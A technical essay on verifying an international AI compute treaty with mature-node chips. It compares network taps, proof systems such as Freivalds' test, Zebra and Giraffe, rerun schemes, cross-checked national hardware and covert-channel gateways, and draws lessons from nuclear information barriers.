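That is a worst case, in which the host controls every answer and the whole cluster is busy. Software that gives identical output on every run would close most of the gap. The host could still send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures, enough for a short message but not a model.

### Sampling the cluster traffic

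A sampling tap checks a small, random part of the traffic. Cankaya describes a unit of 256 accelerators whose links to the rest of the cluster can carry 205 Tb/s. His design puts a passive splitter on every link and uses an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the hashing hardware. Keeping 0.01% of the traffic reduces the load to about 20 Gb/s, which five hashing engines running at 500 MHz can handle.

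Sampling reduces the hashing work but not the lane speed. While the module is connected to a 400 Gb/s link, its receiver has to run at 400 Gb/s, so this design still needs receivers that are hard to build on mature nodes.

The chance of catching a hidden job depends on how many transfers it makes. If the tap records a random 0.01% of transfers, a job with 100 transfers has about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, and one with 30,000 has about a 95% chance. A long training run across many racks makes far more than 30,000 transfers, but a short job, or one that stays inside a rack, could easily escape detection. Cankaya warns that a single one of Nvidia's planned 576-accelerator racks could train a model that counts as frontier today.

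Inspectors must also be able to recognise a sampled transfer as undeclared. Cankaya suggests that the host label each transfer with its job and training step, so that inspectors can rerun that step and compare the results. A hash is of little use if the rerun differs in even one bit, so the tap might have to keep the data itself. At 20 Gb/s, each unit would have to store 216 terabytes a day, so the sampling rate would probably have to be much lower.

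### Placing the module on a control path

A module can also supervise the accelerators without receiving their data. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's control module, which already receives information such as power use. The control module connects through PCIe, the standard slot for expansion cards. PCIe devices can fall back to 2.5 Gb/s per lane, a rate that a 130 nm chip can reach.

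Petrie and Aarne also describe how trusted processors could control which accelerators work together. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each trusted processor checks the list, creates a key for its own outgoing data and sends the key only to the approved devices. Fast hardware then encrypts the traffic. A treaty chip made at any mature node could do the slow part, exchanging a few keys per job. The verifying state would learn the size and layout of each cluster.

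The weakness of a control path is that the module has to rely on readings from other chips. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker can fake readings more easily when the module is off the main data path. A host that compromised the network cards could send unencrypted data around the approved cluster. Even if the cards were not compromised, the module could detect which accelerators were working together but not what they were computing.

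The control module might also take occasional snapshots of accelerator memory. Reading all 288 gigabytes of a Rubin's memory through one 2.5 Gb/s lane would take about 20 minutes, and the accelerator would have to pause to keep the contents from changing. Four lanes at 8 Gb/s, which 40 and 28 nm products support, would cut that to a little over a minute. The host could run something else between snapshots and restore the declared contents before the next one, unless the snapshots came without warning.

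### Splitting traffic over many modules

Most of these loads can be divided among modules that each handle the traffic of one server or group of racks. The storage network is a good candidate. Cankaya estimates that taps on the storage traffic of a 256-accelerator unit need to handle about 3 Tb/s. Eight treaty chips made at 28 nm, each with 16 lanes of 25 Gb/s, would be enough. Their hashes would show which models and datasets the unit loaded, but the host could still use a declared model for an undeclared purpose after loading it.

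Current storage cables usually have lanes faster than 25 Gb/s, so a device has to spread the traffic over the slower lanes. An ordinary network switch can do this, but it is another complex chip that might drop selected packets. Using more modules also gives the host more places to attack. The treaty should require the host to shut down any link whose module has failed.

### What each node can do at full rate

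The table counts a job as possible only if finished products made at that node have received data fast enough for it. It assumes the parties choose suitable ports for the front end and storage.

| Job | 130 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing reports, approving clusters, reading power meters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hashing the front end of 256 accelerators (about 1 Gb/s) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
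| Hashing a 100 Gb/s front-end or storage link | No | No | With ten lanes | With four lanes |
| Hashing one 800 Gb/s cluster cable | No | No | No | Laboratory receivers only |
| Hashing NVLink or memory traffic | No | No | No | No |

The 40 nm entry relies on an older form of 100 Gb/s Ethernet, with ten lanes of 10 Gb/s, that few data centres still use. 130 nm is fast enough for a treaty that involves tapping only the front end, one slow port at a time. The main reason to choose 28 nm is to handle faster front-end or storage links, because existing 28 nm products are easily fast enough for four-lane 100 Gb/s Ethernet.

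## Using a slow trusted chip to check a fast untrusted one

A mature-node chip is far too slow to repeat everything an AI accelerator does, but checking a result can take much less work than computing it. A treaty chip could therefore just check the results of an untrusted leading-edge chip. This works well for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of an accelerator's work. More general methods exist, but they suit a 180 nm checker better than a 28 nm one, and none of them can show that the accelerator ran no other computation.

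### Checking a matrix product

Suppose an accelerator multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and reports the product *C*. The usual method takes *n*³ multiplications, but a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks *C* with about 3*n*². The checker picks a column *r* of *n* random bits and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. It computes *Br* first, which is a single column, so it never has to multiply two matrices together. If *C* is correct, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* always match.

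For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50.

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

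A wrong product has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one test. If *C* is wrong, then *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry in some column *j*. The test misses the error only if *Dr* is all zeros. Flipping bit *j* of *r* changes *Dr*, so at most one of the bit's two values can make *Dr* all zeros. After *k* independent tests, the chance of missing the error is at most 1/2^*k*, which is less than one in a million for 20 tests. If the checker works modulo a prime *p* and picks the entries of *r* from 0 to *p* − 1, the bound for one test falls to 1/*p*.

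For *n* = 4,096, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes 69 billion multiplications, while testing the result once takes 50 million, about 1,400 times fewer. But the checker must still read all three matrices, about 100 MB at two bytes per number. An accelerator that does 10^15 multiplications a second finishes this product in 69 microseconds, so the checker would have to receive about 12 Tb/s to check every product. A 28 nm chip with 16 lanes of 25 Gb/s could read about one of every 29 products. It would need only about 50 multipliers running at 500 MHz to check what it read.

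The accelerator must commit to *C* before it receives *r*, or it could choose an error that cancels out in the test. The test also needs exact arithmetic, but accelerators usually round their results, so an honestly computed product can fail. The checker could tolerate small differences, which would let small falsifications through, or the parties could require whole-number formats for the work they want to check.

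### A proof for other calculations

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) presented Zebra, a pair of chip designs that can check a wider range of calculations. (An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular job.) An untrusted advanced foundry makes one chip, the prover, and a trusted foundry makes the other, the verifier, on an older process. The prover runs the calculation, returns the result and then responds to the verifier's random queries about the intermediate steps. The verifier will almost certainly reject a wrong result, whatever the foundry did to the prover, including altered doping and tiny analog triggers that inspectors may miss under a microscope.

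Zebra treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. The verifier condenses the reported outputs into one number, using a random choice that the prover can't predict. The prover then has to justify this number with a claim about the layer before, and so on back to the inputs, which the verifier already knows. A false output forces the prover to make a false claim about every layer, unless a random choice happens to hide the error.

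Each step back uses the sum-check protocol. Suppose the prover claims that *g*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + 2*ab* sums to 4 over the four ways of setting *a* and *b* to 0 or 1.

- The prover adds up over *b* alone and sends the result, 4*a*. The verifier confirms that the values at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 add up to 4.
- The verifier picks a random value for *a*, say 5. The prover now has to justify a total of 20, so it sends *g*(5, *b*) = 5 + 10*b*. The verifier confirms that the values at *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 add up to 20.
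- The verifier picks a random value for *b*, say 3, and computes *g*(5, 3) = 35 for itself. The prover's formula also gives 35, so the verifier accepts.

A prover that claimed a total of 5 would have to send a different formula at the start, such as 5*a*. That formula agrees with 4*a* only at *a* = 0, so a random *a* would almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim to prove. For a calculation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, done modulo 2^61 − 1, a false result has less than one chance in 10^15 of passing.

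### When the pair beats the trusted chip alone

Wahby and colleagues mainly modelled a 350 nm verifier with a 7 nm prover, and compared the pair with a 350 nm chip that runs the calculation directly. They synthesised the basic circuits at 350 and 45 nm and scaled the results to other nodes, but did not manufacture the chips. A multiplication used 220 nanojoules at 350 nm and 0.21 nanojoules at 45 nm.

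If half the operations in the 20-layer calculation are multiplications, running it directly takes about 164,000 multiplications. By the paper's cost formulas, the verifier does about 100,000, nearly all to process the inputs and outputs, and the prover does 64 million. The pair therefore saves energy only if a multiplication on the prover's node takes roughly a thousandth of the energy it takes on the verifier's.

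Zebra outperformed the trusted 350 nm chip alone only when the two nodes were more than a decade apart and the calculation had tens of thousands of operations. On the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, it roughly matched the 350 nm chip at 1,024 points and did two to three times better at larger sizes. It did about twice as well on several hundred parallel elliptic-curve multiplications, a common step in cryptography. Even then, the pair was orders of magnitude less efficient than the advanced chip running the calculation without a proof.

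The trusted nodes in the study ranged only from 180 to 500 nm. By the earlier estimates for a security controller, energy per operation falls about 220-fold from 180 to 5 nm and about eightfold from 28 to 5 nm. Neither reduction is enough for Zebra to save energy on the 20-layer example.

The verifier receives the description of the calculation as data, so the same chip can check a new calculation without a redesign, which would suit a treaty. But it also needs fresh preparatory data for every run, which someone trusted has to produce. At 10,000 runs a second and 10,000 bytes per run, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. Wahby and colleagues assume that the operator regularly receives a new encrypted drive. The data on the drives determines the verifier's random questions, so a state that could read it in advance could prepare false answers.

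### Counting the cost of preparation

A year later, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues) called the daily drives a "preposterous assumption" and presented a successor, Giraffe. Giraffe's verifier does the preparation itself, and the paper's comparison includes the resources this takes. Giraffe runs many copies of one calculation on different inputs, so one round of preparation serves all of them.

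With a 350 nm verifier and a 7 nm prover, Giraffe uses the same energy as a 350 nm chip working alone at about 30 copies of the calculation. With more copies, it uses roughly a third to a fifth as much. It does less well on chip area for a given speed. When there are many copies, the prover's work falls to about ten times that of the calculation itself.

Whether this saves energy therefore depends on the trusted chip's node. Going from 28 to 5 nm cuts energy use eightfold, which doesn't cover a tenfold overhead, so a 28 nm chip would use less energy doing the calculation itself. For a 180 nm chip the gap is 220-fold, so handing the calculation to the 5 nm chip should still save energy.

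A treaty could accept a less favourable comparison, because the accelerators will run the work anyway. If proving took ten times as much computation as the work itself, proving a random 0.1% of the work would use about 1% of their capacity. The harder problem is that AI calculations don't fit the method well. Neural networks use comparisons and ordinary fixed-width numbers, which both take a very large number of operations when rewritten as additions and multiplications modulo a prime. Giraffe's software can leave the awkward parts of a program to the verifier. But in the main example the system can handle only about 80 million operations at once, while a language model with 10 billion weights needs about 10 billion multiplications to produce one token.

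### Rerunning a random part

A checker can avoid proofs by repeating a small part of the work. Petrie and Aarne, for example, want to double-check one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 processing blocks. A 28 nm chip could keep up with the block continuously. A 180 nm chip would be too slow for that, but it could record a short burst of the block's inputs and outputs and repeat the computation more slowly. The largest possible 180 nm chip could check about a fortieth of the block's work while drawing around 35 watts.

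If one of 192 blocks always returns false results and the checker picks a block at random each time, it takes about 574 checks to reach a 95% chance of catching the bad block. If half the blocks return false results, five checks give a 97% chance of catching at least one. A block that returns false results only in one short burst will almost certainly go undetected.

The accelerator would have to commit to the results of all 192 blocks, for example by sending hashes, before it learned which block the checker had picked. The checker also needs the real data. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia lets other devices read an accelerator's memory directly, though an attacker might fake these readings too. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects customers' data, also currently blocks this access.

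### An instructor and an executor

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, proposes splitting the work between two devices in the closed facility where inspectors check sampled records. A small trusted device, called the instructor, controls a powerful accelerator, called the executor, which can be an ordinary commercial product.

Suppose the host claims that a certain model produced a certain answer. The instructor gives the executor the model and the inputs but withholds the claimed answer so that the executor can't simply repeat it. The executor reruns the model and returns its own answer, which the instructor compares with the host's.

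The instructor only has to compare data, manage memory, read file headers and check software signatures. A 130 nm chip could do all this, because the facility processes small samples and can do so slowly. The draft suggests using FPGAs and says they may need to be custom-made.

Withholding the claim from the executor doesn't help if the host can hide the false answer in the inputs and someone has altered the executor to look for it. A Chinese inspector using an American accelerator to check an American data centre would have reason to worry about this. The trick would be harder if each side ran its own instructor and executor. An instructor could also apply Freivalds' test to some of the executor's matrix products, if the executor computed them in exact arithmetic.

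Rounding differences between accelerators are a problem here too. The draft cites a method called Verde, which gets identical results on several Nvidia accelerator models by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit numbers. A host could use Verde only if it ran the original job the same way, which would probably slow the job down.

### Policing the traffic between chips

Many advanced processors consist of several small chips, called chiplets, on a shared silicon base called an interposer. An ordinary interposer contains only the wires that connect the chiplets. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues propose adding security circuits to the interposer and making it at a trusted plant on a mature node. The chiplets can then come from the open market, and the researchers assume that these chiplets contain trojans or run malicious software.

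Every message between chiplets has to pass through the interposer. The interposer hardwires each chiplet's identity, so one chiplet can't impersonate another, and delivers each message only to the intended chiplet. It also checks each access to shared memory against a set of rules. Nabeel and colleagues designed a system with 64 small Arm processors and tested it against several attacks in simulation.

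The interposer controls which chips communicate, but it doesn't check their arithmetic. In an AI accelerator, it could measure or limit traffic to memory and to other accelerators. The design assumes that users won't attack the system physically, but treaty verifiers have to assume that the host might.

Size would be a serious drawback, because the interposer would have to extend under the memory chips and all of a Blackwell's silicon, whose area is nearly twice what a factory can print in one exposure. At the microscope speeds in the Red Team study, photographing one layer of a 1,600 mm² interposer at 90 nm would take about three years. The accelerator's maker would also have to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protections would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI development.

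### Which verification tasks fit

| Task | Is checking much cheaper than doing the work? | Practical method |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming matrix products in a declared job | Yes, with exact arithmetic | Freivalds' test |
| Confirming a training step or a model's answer | Usually only by sampling | Rerun on an executor |
| Confirming a hash of network traffic | No | Compute the hash again |
| Searching a model's answers for banned uses | No | Rerun the search on other hardware |
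| Showing that no undeclared job ran | No | Network taps, power meters and inspections |

Checking a model's answer can be faster than producing it because the weights are read from memory far fewer times. A model generates one token at a time and has to read its weights again for each, though several users can share each reading. An executor that already has the whole answer can process all the tokens together, with about the same amount of arithmetic.

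The last task is the hardest to do this way. An accelerator could return correct, fully proven results for a declared job and still train a banned model in its spare time. Checking results would help only if inspectors also knew how much work the hardware could have done, and if the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of it.

### Keeping data secret from the untrusted chip

A correct result is no evidence that the chip kept its data secret. An executor might hold a host's model weights and its customers' messages, and an altered one could return correct answers while leaking them by radio. Zebra's designers assume that the prover can communicate only with the verifier, and suggest separate power supplies and shielding. MIRI's draft would keep each executor in a guarded facility with no outside connection, and warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in that setting.

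An altered executor could also leak information through the check. If it deliberately returns a wrong answer, the failed comparison reveals one bit to anyone who sees the verdict. The draft therefore proposes that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if faults exceed it.

The trusted chip can hide some of the data from the untrusted one by adding random numbers to it. Suppose the trusted chip needs the product of an input *X* and weights *W*. It can add a random matrix *R* and send *X* + *R* to the untrusted chip, which returns (*X* + *R*)*W*. The trusted chip then subtracts *RW*, which it has stored in advance, to get *XW*. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime, *X* + *R* reveals nothing about *X*. But the untrusted chip still has access to *W*, which the host probably most wants to protect. A trusted machine also has to compute a new *RW* for every input, which takes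 as much work as the original product.

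## Whether a treaty needs a chip both sides trust

A treaty may not need a chip that both sides trust. Naci Cankaya of MIRI argues this in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* and advises researchers to give very low priority to general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Under his plan, each state trusts only its own chips and checks everything the other's chips send out. This looks workable for hashing network traffic, though nobody has built it yet. Each state would still need a safe factory for its own chips, and mature nodes provide one.

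### Own chips joined by passive optics

Suppose a Chinese-made tap hashes the traffic of an American data centre. China trusts the tap and the United States doesn't. Cankaya's design works like this:

1. The tap hashes each group of packets and sends the hashes out on an optical fibre. It adds no timestamps, because it could hide data in their last digits.
2. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the Americans a copy of everything the tap sends. They recompute the hashes from their own record of the traffic, so any extra or altered bit shows up as a mismatch.
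3. The tap could still signal through the timing of its pulses or slight changes in the light. An American device therefore converts the light to an electrical signal and sends it on with a fresh laser, at times of its own choosing.
4. That device might alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the Chinese tap, which compares the copy with what it sent.

Neither state has to trust the other's electronics, but both have to inspect the splitters, the shielding around the equipment, and the parts that keep light moving in one direction. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so it has no logic to corrupt. If a microscope isn't enough to check it, inspectors can put in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

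The Chinese tap has no secure way to report a mismatch it finds in the last step, because its only outgoing line runs through the American device. Cankaya lists this as an open question. He also suggests that taps sign summaries of their hashes, so that the Americans can't substitute false ones. But the Chinese tap would then hold a secret key inside an American building, where the host could try to extract it. The tap could also hide stolen data in the random number that many signature schemes put in each signature, so the states would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

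Similar cross-checks apply in the closed room where the host submits the data behind randomly chosen hashes. Cankaya wants at least three small computer clusters there, one trusted by the host, one by the verifying state and one by a third party. Splitters send the same data to all three. Each cluster reruns the declared work, using the split between instructor and executor, and checks whether the work followed the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if all three clusters agree.

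### Hiding places in ordinary traffic

A hash fixes which bytes left the data centre, but the host could still hide the results of a secret job in bytes that nobody can check. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the data centre's outside connection that removes many of these hiding places. It overwrites several numbers in packet headers that the sender can choose freely, such as the starting number of a connection.

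Predictable replacements would let outsiders hijack connections, so the two states choose random ones together. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR. For example, 0110 and 1010 combine to give 1100, though the actual numbers would be much longer. The result is random as long as either device chose randomly, and the hashes stop a device from changing its number after receiving the other's. A device could still withhold its number if the result would not suit its owner, so the states would have to count refusals.

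The host could also hide data in the timing of packets. If the gateway releases packets in batches every 10 milliseconds, a 100 Gb/s link can carry up to 625,000 small packets per batch. By varying the number, the host could send about 19 bits per batch, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix the order and the number of packets per connection, so that the host could signal mainly by opening and closing connections.

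Nobody has tested the gateway in hardware. A Python simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, roughly 2,500 times too slow for a 100 Gb/s link, though other groups have built similar filters that run at full speed. The design also assumes that the host has no other way to get data out, such as by radio or through the power lines.

The AI model's own answers remain the place where the most information could be hidden. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to measure how much hidden information an answer could contain. The verifying state picks an output at random, and the host must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. If that computation gives a token a probability of *p*, the token contains −log₂ *p* bits that the computation doesn't explain. That is about 0.014 bits at *p* = 0.99 and 1 bit at *p* = 0.5. The host could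 rerun the computation in an enclosure that the verifying state controls, or the verifying state could rerun it in the host's enclosure.

Both proposals could eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the host prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing the model or the data. The verifying state's chips would then not have to handle the host's secrets. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 accelerators could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifying state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

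These proofs work on whole numbers and don't yet reproduce an accelerator's rounding exactly. The verifying state would still need a tap to know which traffic the host has to explain.

### Chips from rival makers in one device

In the two-bloc version of flexHEG, the rival chips share one device and a comparison circuit that both blocs have to trust. Cankaya's design doesn't need that circuit because each state makes the comparison on its own equipment. Aarne and Petrie think duplicating the chips might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which they don't think would rule out the approach.

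Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc build the protective enclosures for the other's accelerators. Each bloc would then have a reason to make the enclosures hard to open.

Mavroudis and colleagues built a working prototype, Myst, that does not depend on trusting any single chip. It has 120 smart cards on one circuit board, in 40 groups of three. The three cards in a group come from different manufacturers and each hold part of one signing key, which never exists whole in one place.

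To create the key, each card picks a secret number *xᵢ* and computes a public value *xᵢG*, where *G* is an agreed point on an elliptic curve. The cards exchange hashes of their public values before revealing them, so no card can tailor its value to the others'. The sum of the public values is the group's public key. To sign, each card produces a partial signature with its secret number, and the device adds the partial signatures. Two dishonest cards can't recover the private key while the third keeps its number secret.

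The whole board made 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second. A signature took about 517 milliseconds however many cards shared the key, not counting some preparation that the cards did in advance. One group of cards could therefore sign one summary a second, which may be all a treaty module needs. Sharing a key among more cards slowed decryption by less than 1%, and creating a key took about 90 milliseconds longer for each extra card.

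Myst doesn't check whether the statements it signs are true. Someone who takes over an authorised computer can't extract the key but can get a false statement signed. To prevent this in a treaty module, each maker's chip would have to hash the traffic itself before signing, which is far beyond what a smart card can do.

Mavroudis and colleagues give the chance that a group is secure as 1 − *p*^*k*, where *p* is each maker's chance of being compromised and *k* is the number of makers. With *p* = 10% and three makers, the chance is 99.9%. The formula assumes the risks are independent and equal, which they wouldn't be under a treaty. China would assume the American chip was working against it, so nearly all its protection would come from its own chip.

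If the outputs of all the chips have to match, a state with its own uncompromised chip in the device is safe even if all the other makers collude. States without their own chip don't have this protection. A maker could also become part of the collusion involuntarily, for example if American intelligence had compromised the Chinese chip at its factory.

The price of unanimity is that any one maker can halt the system. A group could instead accept signatures from some of its chips, but this makes forgery easier:

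| Chips that must sign | Chips needed to forge a report | Chips needed to halt reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

With only two makers, no rule protects against both forgery by one chip and a halt by one chip. Adding a third maker solves this only if neither rival controls it, and China might doubt that a European chip was neutral. Adding more groups doesn't help either, because a maker whose cards sit in all 40 groups of the Myst board can stop all 40 at once.

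A halt can lock the accelerator in a flexHEG device, so a rival could trigger one to disrupt a data centre. In Cankaya's closed room, a halt only blocks the verdict, which a host that had broken the treaty might welcome. Cankaya would treat every disagreement as grounds for an investigation, but a deliberate fault can look the same as an accidental one.

### The nuclear precedent

Cankaya supports his advice with the record of nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent decades working on a device called an information barrier. It measures the radiation from a warhead and shows the inspector only whether the object passes. The host fears that the device will reveal the weapon's design, and the inspector fears a hidden switch that lets a fake warhead pass.

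TRIS, an American system more than 20 years old, reduces the measurement to 16 numbers and compares them with a stored template. This takes 30 to 60 seconds. Kütt and Glaser (2017), in *Vintage Verification*, praised the simple test but criticised the hardware, which included a processor with about 4 million transistors and a reprogrammable chip. According to the TRIS manual, which they quoted, the host must supply the equipment because protecting secrets comes first. The inspector therefore has to rely on equipment from the party under inspection.

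Part of the problem was secrecy about the devices themselves. *Information barrier experimental* notes that research groups typically didn't publish their designs in detail and presents an open-source alternative. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser (2021) argue for common hardware and software that many people have tested.

The closest precedent for a mature-node chip uses a much older process than 180 nm. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors and features of 8 micrometres. An Apple IIe home computer did all the analysis, and the system could detect subtle differences between radiation signatures in two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser argue that the chip's designers never imagined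 this use, so they had little reason to plant a back door for it.

No rival nuclear powers seem to have adopted an information barrier under a treaty. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable and widely accepted system. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* still describes getting each party to trust the measuring system as a major challenge, and tries supplying the hardware and its built-in software separately.

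This record is weaker evidence against a treaty chip than it first appears, because past treaties didn't require an information barrier. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) notes that agreements have relied on fairly simple ways of counting warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, whose on-site inspections of weapons mostly used simple measurements. Governments therefore had little pressing need to approve a complicated device.

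But the lack of a trusted device also shaped the treaties. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* explains that agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia focused on missiles and bombers partly because inspecting warheads could have revealed their designs. New START has expired and no nuclear arms control agreement is in force, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), so a new test of whether a treaty needs such a device is unlikely soon.

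A false result is also harder to expose later in a nuclear inspection, because the inspector may never see the raw measurement. With a treaty chip, the host can recompute a hash at once, and the verifying state can later demand the data behind it. However, an information barrier can take minutes to process 16 numbers, while a treaty chip may have to hash a billion bits every second, which is faster than a 6502 running at 1 MHz could read them.

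Some nuclear researchers have avoided electronics altogether, which supports Cankaya's preference for passive parts. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used detectors containing tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The researchers could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

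### What a state's own chips still require

Cankaya's rule that a state should trust only chips made at home conflicts with his wish to build the system from parts already on sale, such as FPGAs. AMD, a leading American supplier of FPGAs, has most of its chips made in Taiwan, and those chips fail his test even for the United States. A state that applied the rule strictly would need to make its own chips in its own factories, and mature nodes are the obvious place for China and the United States to start.

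If the host can recompute every hash, it has much less need to photograph the verifying state's chip, so the reason for choosing mature nodes changes. Making the chip at home then matters more than large features, and a state could use its most advanced domestic process. China would still have a problem with fast cables, because the receivers now sold for them use 5 or 3 nm processes that it can't match at home.

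A newly made chip on an old process also lacks the main advantage of the 6502, because the new chip's manufacturer knows what it is for. The parties could look for unused FPGAs made before anyone proposed AI treaties, but armies and telephone companies already used FPGAs then, so a spy agency could have had other reasons to tamper with them.

The case for a jointly trusted chip is much stronger when the chip has one fixed job. Cankaya wants the taps to be minimal and impossible to reprogram. A SHA-256 engine of 20,000 gates has about 80,000 transistors, roughly 19 times as many as the 6502 but a fiftieth as many as the TRIS processor. Photographing one of its layers would take about an hour and a half at the Red Team study's speed for 90 nm. The security controller described earlier would have about 2 million transistors in its logic alone, and it runs software, so inspectors would have far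 more to check. Even the small engine could contain altered doping, but the host recomputes the hashes and would catch a wrong one whatever the cause.

Treaties with many members are another reason to keep working on a shared chip. If ten states each insisted on their own tap, ten receivers would have to share the light from a 10% splitter, which is barely enough for one receiver on the fastest cables. If each tap caused one false mismatch every 1,000 days, a data centre with ten taps would have one every 100 days. With a shared chip, the ten states could each send an inspection team, while the host installed only one kind of device. Smaller states could instead, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, rely on the two blocs' chips checking each other, if they trust the blocs not to collude.

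### Lead times

Cankaya's most practical objection to new silicon is that it would arrive too late. He wants a system that states can deploy in weeks or months, while new AI hardware takes years. No one has demonstrated deployment that fast. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Testing it against skilled attackers and producing it in quantity would take longer.

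A new treaty chip would take roughly one and a half to four and a half years to design, make and check if the first version works. Petrie and Aarne allow 10 to 40 person-years for designing a guarantee processor, which is one to four years for a team of ten. Making the wafers takes a couple of months, and the standard durability test takes six weeks. Imaging 16 chips, one from each lot of wafers, would take four microscopes about two months at 90 nm. A simple hashing chip should be at the quicker end of the range. OpenTitan took longer. Google announced the project in November 2019, and production began in February 2025.

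| Route | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Demonstration gateway | A few months, by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate |
| New treaty chip on a mature node | 1.5 to 4.5 years |
| OpenTitan, from announcement to production | Just over 5 years |
| Accelerators with built-in protections displacing older ones | 3.7 to 7.9 years, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate |

A separate treaty chip avoids the longest delay in the table, because the host can attach it to its existing accelerators. It is still too slow for an agreement that has to start within months. The parties could begin with FPGA taps and cross-checks, publish the RTL, and make chips from the same RTL in their own factories a few years later.
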